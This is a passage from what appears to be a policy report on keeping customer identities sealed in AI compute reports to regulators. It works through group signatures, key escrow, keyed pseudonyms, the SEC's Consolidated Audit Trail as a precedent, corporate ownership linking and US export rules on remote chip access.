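The judge algorithm protects customers from a key holder that decrypts one name and announces another. Bellare and colleagues have the key holder publish the decrypted contents together with $r$. Anyone can then encrypt the contents again with the same $r$ and check that the result is $C$. In the toy example, identity 9 with $r = 3$ gives (8, 2). The key holder can't blame company 12 instead, because no $r$ turns 12 into (8, 2). For this check to work, the encryption method must let the key holder recover $r$ as well as the name. Plain ElGamal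 doesn't allow that, so in the scheme of Quispe and colleagues, which uses ElGamal, the key holder gives a zero-knowledge proof instead.

### From one manager to several parties

David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst introduced group signatures in 1991. In their setting, as Bellare and colleagues describe it, a single manager ran the group and held a secret key for identifying who had made any signature.

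Kilian and Petrank divided the manager's job between an issuer and one or more escrow agents. Their main example is a parking garage. The owner needs to know that a driver is entitled to enter but normally has no reason to know who the driver is. If someone commits a murder there, however, the police will want to know who was inside. The escrow agent does nothing until then, so if it is secure hardware, its owner can keep it in a bank vault. In the version that separates the roles most, people can appoint an agent without its knowledge, as long as it has a public key. A court could therefore act as key holder for compute reports without having to respond to each filing.

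They also thought that identity escrow had better incentives than key escrow, in which a third party can recover the keys to people's encrypted messages. Two people who want a private conversation only lose by taking part in key escrow, so they have reason to get around it. In the garage, the owner wants the escrow to work, and the driver reveals less than by showing an identity card. A cloud customer whose only alternative was reporting by name would be in much the same position as the driver.

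In Kilian and Petrank's efficient version, however, the escrow agent recovers only a number and has to ask the issuer whose it is. If the issuer refuses or no longer exists, the name stays hidden. They point out that some users may welcome this as extra protection. For compute it looks like a liability, because a private registrar acting as issuer could go bankrupt while its customers' reports were still of interest. They suggest that the issuer could send the escrow agent an updated list of members, but the agent would then have a list of every enrolled customer before it had identified anyone from a report.

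Kilian and Petrank argued for security only informally, and told readers so. In 2003, Bellare, Micciancio and Warinschi formally defined security for group signatures. They proved that two strong properties imply the many overlapping requirements proposed since 1991, and that a scheme with both properties exists under a standard assumption. Their construction was too slow to use, so they presented it as a demonstration that such schemes are possible. It also fixed the list of members at the start.

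In a second paper titled *Foundations of Group Signatures*, Bellare, Shi and Zhang (2004) extended the definitions to groups that people join over time, such as a register of cloud customers. In *Short Group Signatures*, Boneh, Boyen and Shacham (2004) cut the signature to under 200 bytes, about the size of the standard RSA signatures long used to secure websites. This reduction removed most of the practical objections. Their security proof treats the hash function as if it were perfectly random, a common idealisation that the 2003 construction had avoided.

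### What the definitions promise

Bellare and colleagues define anonymity through a game. An attacker picks two members, say the companies Alder and Birch, and a message. One of the two signs the message, and the attacker has to guess which. The attacker's advantage is

$$\bigl|\Pr[\text{guesses Alder} \mid \text{Alder signed}] - \Pr[\text{guesses Alder} \mid \text{Birch signed}]\bigr|.$$

Advantage runs from 0 for guessing by coin toss to 1 for always being right. A scheme is anonymous if no attacker with realistic computing power can get an advantage noticeably above 0. The attacker may hold the secret signing keys of all members, including Alder and Birch, and may ask the key holder to open any signature except the one in question. An official who had seen dozens of past unmaskings and hired staff from every customer would still only be able to guess who signed.

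But Alder and Birch sign the same message in this game. Real reports differ in site, size and date, and the definition doesn't cover what those details reveal about the signer.

Traceability means that a set of members can't produce a valid signature that fails to open, or that opens to someone outside the set, even if they pool their secrets and steal the key holder's private key. If Alder lends its credential to Birch, any signature Birch makes with it opens to Alder. That gives Alder a reason to be careful with the credential, although the regulator would start its enquiries with the wrong company.

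Protection against framing means that only Alder can produce a signature that opens to Alder. In stronger versions, such as Quispe and colleagues', this holds even if an attacker controls both the registrar and the key holder. This requires Alder to choose its own secret when it joins. In the 2003 construction, the party that sets up the group generates everyone's secrets and could keep copies.

This protection would stop a provider from inventing a job under a rival's code if the regulator accepts only reports signed by the customer. If the customer signed only at the start of the rental, the provider could still inflate the total afterwards, so the customer would probably have to sign the final report too.

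The usual definitions turn out to be weaker than they look when the officials themselves are dishonest. Krenn, Samelin and Slamanig (2025), in *Foundations of Dynamic Group Signatures*, built a scheme that meets the 2004 definitions and yet allows a malicious key holder to produce valid signatures that belong to no enrolled member, even though the registrar is honest. They designed the scheme to expose the gap, so it doesn't follow that existing schemes fail in this way. They add three requirements to exclude it:

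- every valid signature depends on a certificate that the registrar really issued
- nobody can sign without a member's signing key
- nobody can get an opening accepted that names someone who never enrolled

A government buying such a system would be wise to ask for all three, because a key holder able to create fake customers could fill the regulator's files with reports of large training runs that never took place.

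### Why the regulator cannot add up the runs

An ordinary group signature would defeat the purpose of compute reporting because it makes reports anonymous instead of pseudonymous. The regulator could verify that an enrolled customer signed each part of a split job, but it couldn't link the parts to one customer and add them up.

A better implementation can't fix this, because Bellare and colleagues conclude that anonymity and unlinkability are "technically the same property". In the game, the attacker holds Alder's signing key, so if signatures could be linked, it could sign something as Alder and test whether that signature and the mystery signature come from the same member. If they did, Alder signed, and if not, Birch did. A scheme with linkable signatures therefore needs a weaker definition of anonymity, in which the attacker doesn't hold the keys of the members it is trying to tell apart.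 That is reasonable for compute, since Alder has little reason to give the regulator its key.

Linkable variants add a tag to each signature. The member derives the tag from its secret and proves that it did so correctly, so two signatures by the same member carry matching tags. Computing tags that match across several clouds is a separate problem.

Some schemes make the link available only on demand. Quispe and colleagues describe an earlier system in which an authority can publish a trapdoor, secret information that links all of one user's tags without revealing who the user is. They also describe "traceable signatures", in which the group manager gives a trusted party a trapdoor for one suspect, and the trusted party uses it to find everything the suspect has signed. Both schemes would help a regulator that already had a suspicious report and wanted to find the customer's other activity.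 They would not have caught the split job, because none of its three reports looks suspicious by itself. The regulator can notice such a job only if the tags match from the start.

The nicknames that Quispe and colleagues propose make linking harder still for outsiders. They designed the scheme for payments, where the payer wants to send money to a member without showing the world who receives it. The registrar publishes a master key for each member, consisting of three numbers $(u, v, w)$. Here $w = u^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the member's secret, and $v$ serves as the registrar's certificate. Anyone can make a new nickname for the member by raising all three to the same random power $r$:

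$$nk = (u^r, v^r, w^r).$$

Raising both numbers to the same power preserves the relation between them. With $\alpha = 3$ in the toy arithmetic, $u = 4$ and $w = 18$. Raising both to the fifth power gives 12 and 3, and 3 is still the cube of 12 modulo 23. The member and the key holder can both recognise the member's nicknames, but to everyone else the numbers look unrelated.

This would let a compute provider put a nickname on a report without waiting for the customer. The customer could later search the regulator's files for reports about itself and dispute any that were false. But a provider could just as easily make a nickname for a company that had rented nothing, so the regulator would still need the customer's signature as evidence.

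The key holder would have to do the adding up. It could test every report against every member and return only the totals. Giving the regulator a member's trapdoor to do this itself would be unsafe, because the trapdoor can also be matched to the member's published master key, which would identify the member. The key holder would therefore need the key all year and would lose the advantage of keeping it in a vault. Quispe and colleagues also note that the key holder has to try the members one by one to open a nickname, which hardly matters with a few dozen customers, and that the scheme has no way yet to remove a member.

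### Opening one report

With an ordinary group signature, the key holder can open any report at any time. Yusuke Sakai and colleagues proposed message-dependent opening, which restricts this by adding a second authority, the admitter. As Libert and Joye explain in *Group Signatures with Message-Dependent Opening in the Standard Model*, the opener needs both its own key and a trapdoor that the admitter makes for one particular message. With that trapdoor, the opener can open every signature on that message but no others, and neither authority can open a signature alone.

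The scheme encrypts the customer's identity twice. The inner layer uses identity-based encryption, in which any text can serve as a public key and a central authority can generate the matching private key. The customer encrypts its identity using the message as the public key, then encrypts the result with the opener's public key. To read the identity, the opener removes the outer layer with its own private key and the inner layer with the admitter's trapdoor, which is the private key matching the message.

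Libert and Joye give the example of a metro where passengers sign the current date and time to show that they have a valid pass. If someone commits a crime, the admitter releases the trapdoor for that hour. The police can then identify everyone who travelled in that hour, while journeys at other times stay private.

For compute reports, the designer would set how much a trapdoor opens by choosing what the customer signs. If the signed text includes a unique serial number for each report, one trapdoor opens one report, but if it contains only a category, such as "over $10^{26}$ FLOP, first quarter of 2027", one trapdoor reveals the identity of every customer in it. The category version is closer to the metro example, and it seems dangerous here because a single approval could unmask the whole industry.

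A stable pseudonym removes most of the benefit, because one opening still identifies the customer behind every report under that pseudonym. The technique is useful only if pseudonyms change, for example with each project, so that an opening identifies the customer only in that project's reports.

### Splitting the key

Several bodies can also each hold a share of the key holder's private key, so that none can use it alone. Kilian and Petrank expected most of their protocols to work with several escrow agents. The standard method of splitting a key, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, encodes it in a line or curve.

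Suppose three bodies are to share the ElGamal private key from the earlier example, which is 6, so that any two of them can use it. Whoever sets up the system picks a random slope, say 4, and takes the line

$$f(x) = 6 + 4x \pmod{11}.$$

The three holders receive $f(1) = 10$, $f(2) = 3$ and $f(3) = 7$. The key is the value at $x = 0$, which nobody receives. Two points determine a line, so holders 1 and 3 can work back to it:

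$$7 \times 10 + 5 \times 7 = 105 \equiv 6 \pmod{11}.$$

The multipliers 7 and 5 depend only on the positions 1 and 3 and are public. One holder alone learns nothing about the key. Holder 1, for example, knows only that the line passes through 10 at $x = 1$, and each of the eleven possible keys fits exactly one slope. To require $t$ holders instead of two, the designer uses a curve of degree $t - 1$, which takes $t$ points to determine.

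The holders don't have to bring the key together to use it. Take the sealed identity (8, 2). Holder 1 raises the 8 to its share and gets $8^{10} = 3$, and holder 3 gets $8^{7} = 12$. They combine the results with the same multipliers, $3^7 \times 12^5 = 13$, and divide 2 by 13 to obtain the identity, 9. At realistic sizes neither has learned the other's share, and the full key has not existed on any machine since the setup. (Holders can avoid even that exposure by generating the shares jointly.)

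If two of three shares are enough to reveal a customer's name, any two dishonest holders can reveal every name, and if two holders lose their shares, the names can never be recovered. Choosing which bodies should hold the shares is more a political question than a mathematical one.

Libert and Joye object that shared keys are cumbersome when the police want to open thousands of signatures on the same message, since the keyholders have to cooperate on each one. A compute regulator might want only a handful of openings a year, so the inconvenience would be small. It would arguably be useful, because it makes each request noticeable.

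### Size, speed and quantum computers

Group signatures have been fast enough for everyday use for some time. *CACTI* (Nakatsuka, Ozturk and colleagues, 2020) used the group signatures built into Intel's SGX, a protected area of its processors, to let a web browser prove that it was not behaving like a bot. Producing and checking the whole proof, including the signature, took less than a quarter of a second. This shows that anonymous membership works on ordinary computers, but it provides little evidence about escrow, because Intel's scheme can exclude a misbehaving chip without ever identifying it.

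Quantum computers are a more serious concern. A large one could break ElGamal and the other number-based methods above. Ezerman, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Secure Group Signature Schemes from Code-Based Assumptions*, built a group signature that should resist such a machine, out of problems to do with correcting errors in transmitted data. The signatures were much larger:

| Scheme | Members | Signature size | Meant to resist quantum computers |
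|---|---|---|---|
| Boneh and colleagues | Any number | Under 200 bytes | No |
| Libert and Joye, with message-dependent opening | 1 million | 68 kB | No |
| Ezerman and colleagues, basic version | 256 | 1.07 MB | Yes |
| Ezerman and colleagues, basic version | 65,536 | 2.21 MB | Yes |
| Ezerman and colleagues, basic version | 16.8 million | 294 MB | Yes |

Ezerman and colleagues estimated that a leading rival scheme based on lattices needed 579 MB. Their figures are from 2019, and newer schemes may well be smaller. They did not consider their own scheme truly practical, but they had large groups in mind. A megabyte is not a burden for a report about a job that costs over $100 million.

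The small number of customers also makes other schemes usable. In *Isogeny-based Group Signatures and Accountable Ring Signatures in QROM* (Chung, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021), the signature grows with the square of the number of members, which would be impractical for a million members but may be tolerable for thirty. Signatures in competing schemes of the same family grow more slowly, but their designers had proved them secure only against attackers that evaluate the hash function on an ordinary computer. A more awkward limitation is that Chung and colleagues left a full judge algorithm as an open problem. They offer a weaker version that stops a dishonest key holder from incriminating an honest member, and that protection probably matters more than signature size to a company facing an unmasking.

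Someone could also copy the encrypted names today and decrypt them later with a quantum computer. The risk depends on how long the names need to stay secret. The date and size of a training run are sensitive for a year or two and mainly of historical interest after fifteen, so compute customers have less to fear than intelligence agencies do. The simple encrypted field can switch to post-quantum encryption now, since the US standards agency NIST published a standard for it in 2024.

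### When an encrypted field is enough

If the provider already knows its customer, it can encrypt the verified name itself and sign the report. A group signature adds only protection against a provider that encrypts the wrong name, and an auditor can check for that more simply. The provider keeps the random number $r$ for each report. The auditor visits, looks up the customer in the provider's records, encrypts the name again with the same $r$ and compares the result with the $C$ that the regulator received. The auditor sees the name, but the check requires neither the key holder nor a zero-knowledge proof.

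A stable code removes most of the remaining need for group signatures. The registrar can put the code, the sealed name and the customer's public key into one certificate and sign it. The customer attaches the certificate to every report and signs the report with an ordinary signature. The regulator checks both signatures and adds up the totals by code. This links all of a customer's reports, which group signatures are designed to prevent, but the regulator wants them linked so that it can total each customer's use.

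The drawback is that the registrar then holds a list of which code belongs to which customer. Group signatures can prevent this. In the anonymity game of Quispe and colleagues, the attacker holds the registrar's private key and still can't identify the signer. The heavier cryptography is worth having if customers don't trust the registrar, or if their codes change between projects and the registrar must not be able to link the old codes to the new ones. For a first scheme with a few dozen customers who all have ordinary accounts with their providers, an encrypted field and regular audits would probably be enough.

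## Linking one customer's runs across several cloud providers

The developer has split its job among three clouds, and each provider will soon report about $6.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. Any two of these reports total more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, but the regulator can add them together only if they carry the same code. It needs that code on all three reports to see the full size of the job.

If the customer has a registrar's certificate containing a code, the providers can copy the code from it. But then the registrar has a list of which customer has which code, and nobody can file a useful report until a registrar exists. Providers could instead calculate the code from something they already keep on file, such as the customer's company number. They would all have to get the same code without sharing information about their customers, and someone reading the code should not be able to identify the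 company from it.

### Hashing a company number

A plain hash of a company's number gives all three providers the same string, but it doesn't hide the company, because company numbers are public. The Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), for example, is a 20-character code that financial regulators use to identify companies, and anyone can download the register of a few million entries. An ordinary laptop computes over a million hashes a second, so an official could hash the whole register in a few seconds and look up each reported hash in the results, which is known as a dictionary attack.

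A slower hash wouldn't help much. If each hash took a second, a laptop would need about five weeks to try three million companies, but only twenty seconds to try the twenty that could plausibly rent 60,000 chips.

Websites protect stored passwords by adding a random number to each before hashing it. If each provider did that here, the same customer would get a different code from each one, and the runs could not be linked. The providers could instead all add the same secret number. The regulator could then no longer run the attack, but every provider could, and so could anyone else if one provider leaked the number. Lehmann (2019), in *ScrambleDB*, considers it impractical to share one secret among all the sources of data or to rely on a fully trusted service to issue the codes. For compute, such a service would see every customer's name.

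### A keyed code from a service that cannot see the name

Lehmann's alternative is a service that calculates the codes blindly. In the basic version of this technique, the service holds a secret key $k$, and the code for a company with the identifier $id$ is

$$P = H(id)^k.$$

Here $H$ is a hash function whose output is a number suited to the same modular arithmetic as ElGamal encryption. The provider and the service calculate $P$ together:

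1. The provider computes $H(id)$, picks a random number $r$ and sends the service $H(id)^r$.
2. The service raises this to the power $k$ and returns $H(id)^{rk}$.
3. The provider removes $r$ by raising the answer to the power $1/r$, which leaves $H(id)^k$.

In the toy arithmetic modulo 23, suppose the developer's identifier hashes to 3 and the service's key is 7. The code should be $3^7 = 2$. The first cloud picks $r = 4$ and sends $3^4 = 12$, and the service returns $12^7 = 16$. To undo the 4, the cloud raises 16 to the power 3, because exponents work modulo 11 and $4 \times 3 = 12$ leaves a remainder of 1. It gets $16^3 = 2$. The second cloud picks $r = 5$, sends $3^5 = 13$ and receives $13^7 = 9$. It raises this to the power 9 to undo the 5 and gets the same code, $9^9 = 2$.

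The service has seen a 12 and a 13 and can't tell that they concern the same company, because any company's identifier could have produced the 12 with some choice of $r$. The providers can't feasibly calculate $k$ from the answers when the numbers are realistically large. Each provider puts $P$ on its report, and the regulator adds up FLOP by $P$. The regulator can't run the dictionary attack, because it would need $k$ to turn a list of companies into a list of codes.

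All providers have to enter exactly the same identifier. The hash of "Acme Ltd" is unrelated to the hash of "ACME Limited", so the rule would have to specify an identifying number instead of a name, and which number to use if the company has several. The service also has to use the same key $k$ for everyone. If it used another key for one cloud, by mistake or as a favour, that cloud's part of the job would get an unrelated code. To rule this out, the service can publish $g^k$ for a fixed number $g$ and attach to each answer a zero-knowledge proof that it used the same $k$.

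### Unmasking customers with the linking key

Whoever controls $k$ can calculate $H(id)^k$ for every known company and compare the results with the codes on the reports to identify the company behind each one. They can do this without unsealing any identities, sending the key holder a request or notifying a court. With twenty likely companies, it takes well under a second.

The main weakness of keyed codes is that the linking key gives almost the same power as the escrow key, since whoever holds it can unmask any customer they think to test. If the regulator ran the linking service itself, the escrow would protect customers from outsiders but do little to protect them from the regulator.

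Keeping the service separate from the regulator helps, because the key is useless without the reports. But an official could still unmask twenty companies by getting their codes from the service. The law would therefore have to set the same conditions for giving officials such a list of codes as for opening a seal. Several bodies could also share control of $k$, as they could with the escrow key.

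Someone without the key can test names by using the service. A provider can get a rival's code by submitting the rival's identifier as if it were a customer's, and the blinding prevents the service from detecting this. With the code and a leaked copy of the regulator's files, the provider could read the rival's whole history. Limiting the number of requests would stop anyone from testing the entire LEI register, but a provider might normally make twenty requests a year, so the limit would still have to allow enough to test a few rivals. A better safeguard is for the service to respond only when the customer itself proves, in zero knowledge, that the blinded number contains the identifier on its certificate. This requires a registrar again, but the registrar would not hold a list of codes.

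If somebody steals $k$, the service can choose a new key $k'$ and give the regulator the number $k'/k$. Raising an old code to that power turns it into the new one, so the regulator can update its entire archive without learning any names. In the toy example, changing the key from 7 to 3 requires the power 2, because $7 \times 2 = 14$, which is 3 modulo 11. The old code 2 becomes $2^2 = 4$, which is $3^3$ modulo 23. Changing the key doesn't protect reports that have already leaked, because a thief who has them and the old key can still unmask everyone in them.

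### Separate codes for each provider

With the same arithmetic, the service can give each provider its own set of codes. Suppose the service uses the exponent 7 for the first cloud, 5 for the second and 4 for the third. The developer's three reports then carry the codes $3^7 = 2$, $3^5 = 13$ and $3^4 = 12$, which look unrelated.

Camenisch and Lehmann proposed codes of this kind in *(Un)linkable Pseudonyms for Governmental Databases* (2015), together with a central converter that can translate between them. Their motive, explained in *Privacy for Distributed Databases via (Un)linkable Pseudonyms* (2017), is that if every database uses the same identifier for a person, anyone who obtains records from two of them can link the records, and no central authority can limit this. They consider this linkability a massive threat to privacy in systems such as social security.

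To link the three reports, the converter picks a common exponent, say 3. It raises the first code to the power $3/7$, which is 2 modulo 11, and gets $2^2 = 4$. It raises the second to the power $3/5 = 5$ and gets $13^5 = 4$, and the third to the power $3/4 = 9$ and gets $12^9 = 4$. All three reports now carry the code 4.

The converter doesn't need to see any of these codes, because it can work on encrypted ones. An ElGamal ciphertext of $P$ has the form $(g^s, P \cdot Y^s)$, where $Y$ is the recipient's public key and $s$ is random. Raising both parts to the power $e$ gives

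$$(g^{se},\ P^e \cdot Y^{se}),$$

which is a valid encryption of $P^e$. The converter has changed the code without reading it, and only the recipient can decrypt the result. Cryptographers have since built the same idea into group signatures, so that signatures are unlinkable until a converter processes a batch of them.

For compute, the converter would have to run much more often than one that occasionally joins two government databases. To catch split jobs, it would have to translate all recent reports on a schedule, perhaps monthly, into codes valid only for that month's check. But if each check looked back a year, two consecutive checks would contain mostly the same reports. The regulator could match these by size, date and provider, and so link one month's codes to the next. The converter could prevent this by returning only the totals above the threshold, but it would then have to see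 how much compute each report lists. It still wouldn't see names.

The main gain would be protection against leaks, since a thief who stole one provider's reports could not match them with another's by code. Linking would also require the cooperation of a body that could record each check or refuse an improper one. This simple version still has the weakness of the keyed code, because whoever controls the converter's exponents can test names against every provider's codes.

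| Method | What the regulator can link by code | Who can test a list of companies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | All reports | Anyone who sees the codes |
| One secret shared by all providers | All reports | Every provider, and anyone who obtains the secret from one of them |
| Keyed code from a blind service | All reports | Whoever controls the key, and anyone whose requests the service answers |
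| Separate codes and a converter | One provider's reports, and the rest after conversion | Whoever controls the converter's exponents |

Austria has given each resident a different number in each sector of government, such as tax or health, since its E-Government Act of 2004. An authority encrypts the person's number in the central register of residents to produce a secret base number, then hashes the base number together with a code for the sector. Offices in that sector store only the result, so a tax office can't find someone's health file by comparing numbers. If it needs the person's health number, it receives an encrypted version that only the health sector can read.

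A plain hash is safe in Austria because nobody can guess the base number. A compute registrar could also give each company a secret number at enrolment. But for companies, Austria uses the ordinary register number, which is public, so its system is no precedent for hiding a company's identity.

Galindo and Verheul's *Pseudonymized Data Sharing* describes a comparable arrangement in which each researcher receives data under different pseudonyms, and a separate procedure joins two researchers' datasets. American and European compute regulators could similarly hold different codes for the same customers and compare them only where both jurisdictions' laws allowed it.

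### The US Consolidated Audit Trail

The closest working precedent is the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders in American shares and listed options. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ordered its creation after the 2010 "flash crash", which wiped out nearly \$1 trillion in market value within minutes, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. An investor can trade through several brokers on many exchanges, and regulators used to have to piece the orders together from separate systems. A compute regulator would face much the same problem with a training run split across cloud providers.

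CAT gives each customer one code across all brokers. An order of 13 January 2026, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026), describes how:

1. The broker hashes the customer's social security or tax number and sends the result to an isolated subsystem, apart from any other information about the customer.
2. The subsystem transforms the hash a second time to produce the customer's code. The brokers never learn this code.
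3. CAT's operator attaches the code to the customer's orders, using the account identifier that the broker puts on each order.

The second step would be worth copying. In the keyed scheme above, each provider knows its customers' codes, so if the regulator's files leaked, a provider could find its customers' jobs at rival clouds. If the regulator's system transformed every code again on arrival, providers would no longer recognise the codes in the files.

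Like any plain hash, the one in the first step can be reversed by guessing inputs. The Financial Information Forum, a trade group, told the SEC that only a billion social security numbers are possible, so someone with the stored hashes could hash every number and find the matches. It wanted the operator to delete each hash after creating the code. The exchanges that run CAT replied that the system would then fail to recognise returning customers and would issue them a new code every time. They preferred to isolate the hashes and give a few staff temporary access, and the SEC agreed. With a keyed code, the service could recalculate the code from the identifier without looking up a stored hash, but it would have to guard the key.

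CAT at first required much more personal data. In March 2020, in response to concerns from the industry and the exchanges, the SEC exempted them from collecting social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. That left names, addresses and years of birth. In February 2025 the SEC allowed brokers to omit these as well for people with US social security or taxpayer numbers. It reasoned that attackers had become more sophisticated and that regulators could get a name from the broker fairly efficiently when they needed one. The January 2026 order made this exemption permanent, extended it to foreign customers and companies, and had the operator delete the names it already held.

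Surveillance staff can still follow one customer across brokers, accounts and exchanges, which the SEC calls one of CAT's critical innovations. To learn who the customer is, they now look up an account linked to the code and ask the broker. SEC staff report that this can take materially longer but generally doesn't materially impede their investigations. Staff can also no longer narrow a search by name or address, and the SEC concedes that some regulatory work may become too laborious to continue. Better Markets, an advocacy group that opposed the change, argued that it would make market manipulators harder to identify. Exchanges have gone back to sending brokers "blue sheet" requests, and according to the Financial Information Forum, blue sheets contain social security numbers in plain text. Brokers therefore still send some of the most sensitive data, but for particular investigations instead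 of for every customer.

This is good evidence that a regulator can monitor a market using customer codes and ask for names later. The evidence is somewhat weaker because the people who vouch for the new arrangement also wanted the savings, which the exchanges estimate at \$7 million to \$9 million a year. It has little bearing on escrow, because a broker must give the SEC a customer's name on request, and no separate key holder checks the grounds.

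SIFMA, a trade association for the securities industry, objected that once a regulator knows who is behind a code, it can in theory follow that investor's trading forever, including trades unrelated to the original inquiry. The New York Stock Exchange, writing for a group of exchanges, argued that the codes contain no personal information, so they pose no privacy risk. The exchanges may be nearly right about a thief who finds one code among millions. But SIFMA's concern seems much more relevant to compute reporting, because there are a few dozen customers and a public directory of data centres.

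The SEC issued a further order with the same title, *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System* (2026), on 27 March 2026. It gives regulators a table of accounts and codes, and a tool for looking up the code for a known social security or company tax number. Regulators can therefore check a guess about who is behind a code. That is reasonable for the SEC, whose staff may ask for names anyway. But a compute regulator with the same tool could look up the codes of twenty companies by tax number and never need to unseal an identity held in escrow.

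CAT is still in operation, but its future form is undecided. It collected 154 trillion events in 2024. Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life* reports that annual costs, expected to be \$55.8 million, reached over \$248 million in 2025, before cuts reduced the 2026 budget to about \$156 million. A compute scheme would not have this problem, since a year's reports would fit in a spreadsheet. In April the SEC asked the public whether CAT was still necessary, and the topics it listed for comment include the creation of customer codes (Federal Register, 2026).

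On 20 November the SEC (2026) proposed to keep CAT and take direct control of it. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* explains that brokers would report substantially the same information as now, but to the SEC or its designee instead of to a system owned by 29 exchanges and similar bodies. The proposed rule would restrict the data to authorised regulatory staff and regulatory purposes. A compute scheme should probably not copy the move to direct agency control, because the agency that reads the reports would also control how the codes are made.

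### Subsidiaries, shell companies and resellers

All these methods can link only reports that start from the same identifier. If the developer rents the three clouds through three subsidiaries, cryptography can't reveal that the subsidiaries belong together. The registrar has to identify their common ownership and assign them all the identifier of their ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership.

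CAT derives a company's code from an identifier such as its tax number, so subsidiaries with different numbers get different codes. In January the SEC still thought that LEIs and the numbers it gives to large traders could help its staff identify companies with several sub-entities. In March it stopped requiring brokers to report either identifier, to reduce their costs, on the grounds that every customer would still have a code. A compute regulator would need a way to link subsidiaries, because a developer that wants to hide a large run has a strong incentive to use them.

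Companies also don't all have the same kind of identifier. According to the SEC, fewer than 1% of the 4.24 million American legal entities in CAT had an LEI, and about three-quarters of the 143,793 foreign ones had neither an LEI nor an American employer number. A foreign customer may give different brokers different government-issued numbers and end up with several codes. CAT's operator tries to prevent this by telling brokers which number to use. For compute, the registrar could require every customer to have an LEI, which costs very little compared with a contract for tens of thousands of chips.

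LEI records can also name the parent that includes a company in its consolidated accounts, but accounts don't always show who controls the company. A developer could operate through a shell company whose shares belong to a nominee, or through a firm it controls by contract. In such cases, the registrar's best clue may be the source of the company's money. A third of the example job costs over \$40 million at a dollar per chip-hour, and a company with no staff or products would have to explain where it got that much.

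The registrar would need a rule about how much ownership makes two companies one customer, perhaps adapted from the ownership tests in export law. If the rule required more than half of the votes, a joint venture owned equally by two developers would have no parent and would count as a separate customer. Counting the venture's runs towards both owners would close this gap but might push one of them over a threshold because of a run it didn't direct.

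If one enrolled developer buys another, the registrar has to merge their codes. The regulator would then see two codes become one shortly after newspapers reported the purchase, and could easily guess both companies' names. The registrar could wait to merge the codes until all current jobs had ended, but in the meantime the regulator might miss a job that the two companies were running together.

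A reseller rents chips from a cloud and rents them out to its own clients, whom the cloud may not know. If the cloud reports everything under the reseller's code, the regulator adds up the jobs of unrelated clients, and a developer that buys from three resellers never appears in the reports. The reseller could instead get each client's code from the linking service and pass it to the cloud, which could put it on its report without learning the client's name. An auditor would have to check that the reseller wasn't presenting one client as five. The rule would also have to specify who reports, because if both the reseller and the cloud did, a job of $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP would count as $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ and pass the threshold. Putting the same job number on both reports would prevent this.

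### False matches and missed matches

The registrar can miss links between related companies or link unrelated ones. The effect of a missed link depends on how much compute still appears under one code. If the registrar links two of the developer's three subsidiaries, the regulator still sees $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP under one code and has a reason to ask questions. If it links none, the regulator sees three mid-sized customers under separate codes.

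A false match harms the customers. Suppose two unrelated companies each train a model with $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP and are mistakenly given the same code. Their combined total passes the $10^{26}$ threshold, and if passing it automatically reveals customers' identities, both lose their anonymity although neither reached the threshold alone. Accidental collisions between hashes are too unlikely to matter. A false match is more likely to occur because a provider mistypes a company number, a cloud provider enters a reseller's number for all of the reseller's clients, or the registrar mistakes a shared investor for a parent company.

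The key holder can catch many false matches before they do harm. It would open every report under the code, check that they all name the same company, and return the case to the registrar if they don't. This works only if the sealed name is the company that rented the chips and the key holder has a list of that company's parent companies. Customers could also help if the regulator regularly let each one see the jobs filed under its code. A customer could then object to a job it didn't recognize, which would also expose a provider that had invented one.

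Missed matches are harder to find, because codes that the registrar failed to link look like those of ordinary smaller customers. The regulator can look for coincidences, such as three codes that each start a job on 20,000 chips in the same week, and ask the registrar to investigate. Thirty customers make only 435 pairs, so a registrar could check every pair by hand. But if it wrongly linked 1% of them, it would create about four false matches.

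A looser ownership rule results in fewer missed matches but more false ones. If a 25% stake were enough to link two companies, the registrar would catch more disguised subsidiaries but would also link start-ups that only shared an investor. The regulator could use a loose rule to add up runs and decide where to look, then require proof of common control before anyone takes a customer's name out of escrow.

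## Proving nationality and ownership without giving a name

A regulator can use a stable code to see which jobs come from the same customer, but the code doesn't show whether the customer's parent company is in the United States or China. Under American export law, that can determine whether the customer may rent the chips. The registrar already has to investigate ownership to give each corporate group one code. A customer could share some of those findings in a form others can check, while keeping its name sealed.

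### Export rules that depend on the customer

The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is a good test case. It is meant to stop Chinese companies, among others, from renting abroad the American chips they may not import. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that an overseas data centre will use its chips to supply a large amount of compute to a restricted company. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, counts 22 countries in the group, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

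The licence requirement applies above 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP), at one data centre or across several linked ones. A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For an H100 that is $989 \times 16 = 15{,}824$, so the threshold corresponds to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}824} \approx 758 \text{ chips.}$$

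The 60,000-chip job is 79 times as large as one using 758 chips. At 40% utilisation, 758 chips would need more than a year to reach $10^{25}$ FLOP, so the rule covers many customers who would never appear in a compute report.

Summaries of the rule differ on whether the threshold applies to each company or to all of them together. National Law Review refers to access for "a company" from the listed places, and Morrison Foerster to access for "companies". If five unrelated Chinese firms each rent 200 H100s from one data centre, each is well below the threshold of 758, but together they have 1,000. A per-company threshold would require the data centre to know which customers belong to the same group, which stable codes could show. For a combined threshold, it would only need to know whether each customer is from a listed place.

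The Bureau also requires data centres, chip exporters and foreign foundries to investigate their customers, including "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed places. This is wider than the headquarters test, which an American start-up with one small Chinese shareholder passes. The start-up would still have to answer yes to the ownership question, and the Bureau's summary gives no minimum stake. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes ownership or control as part of the licence test itself.

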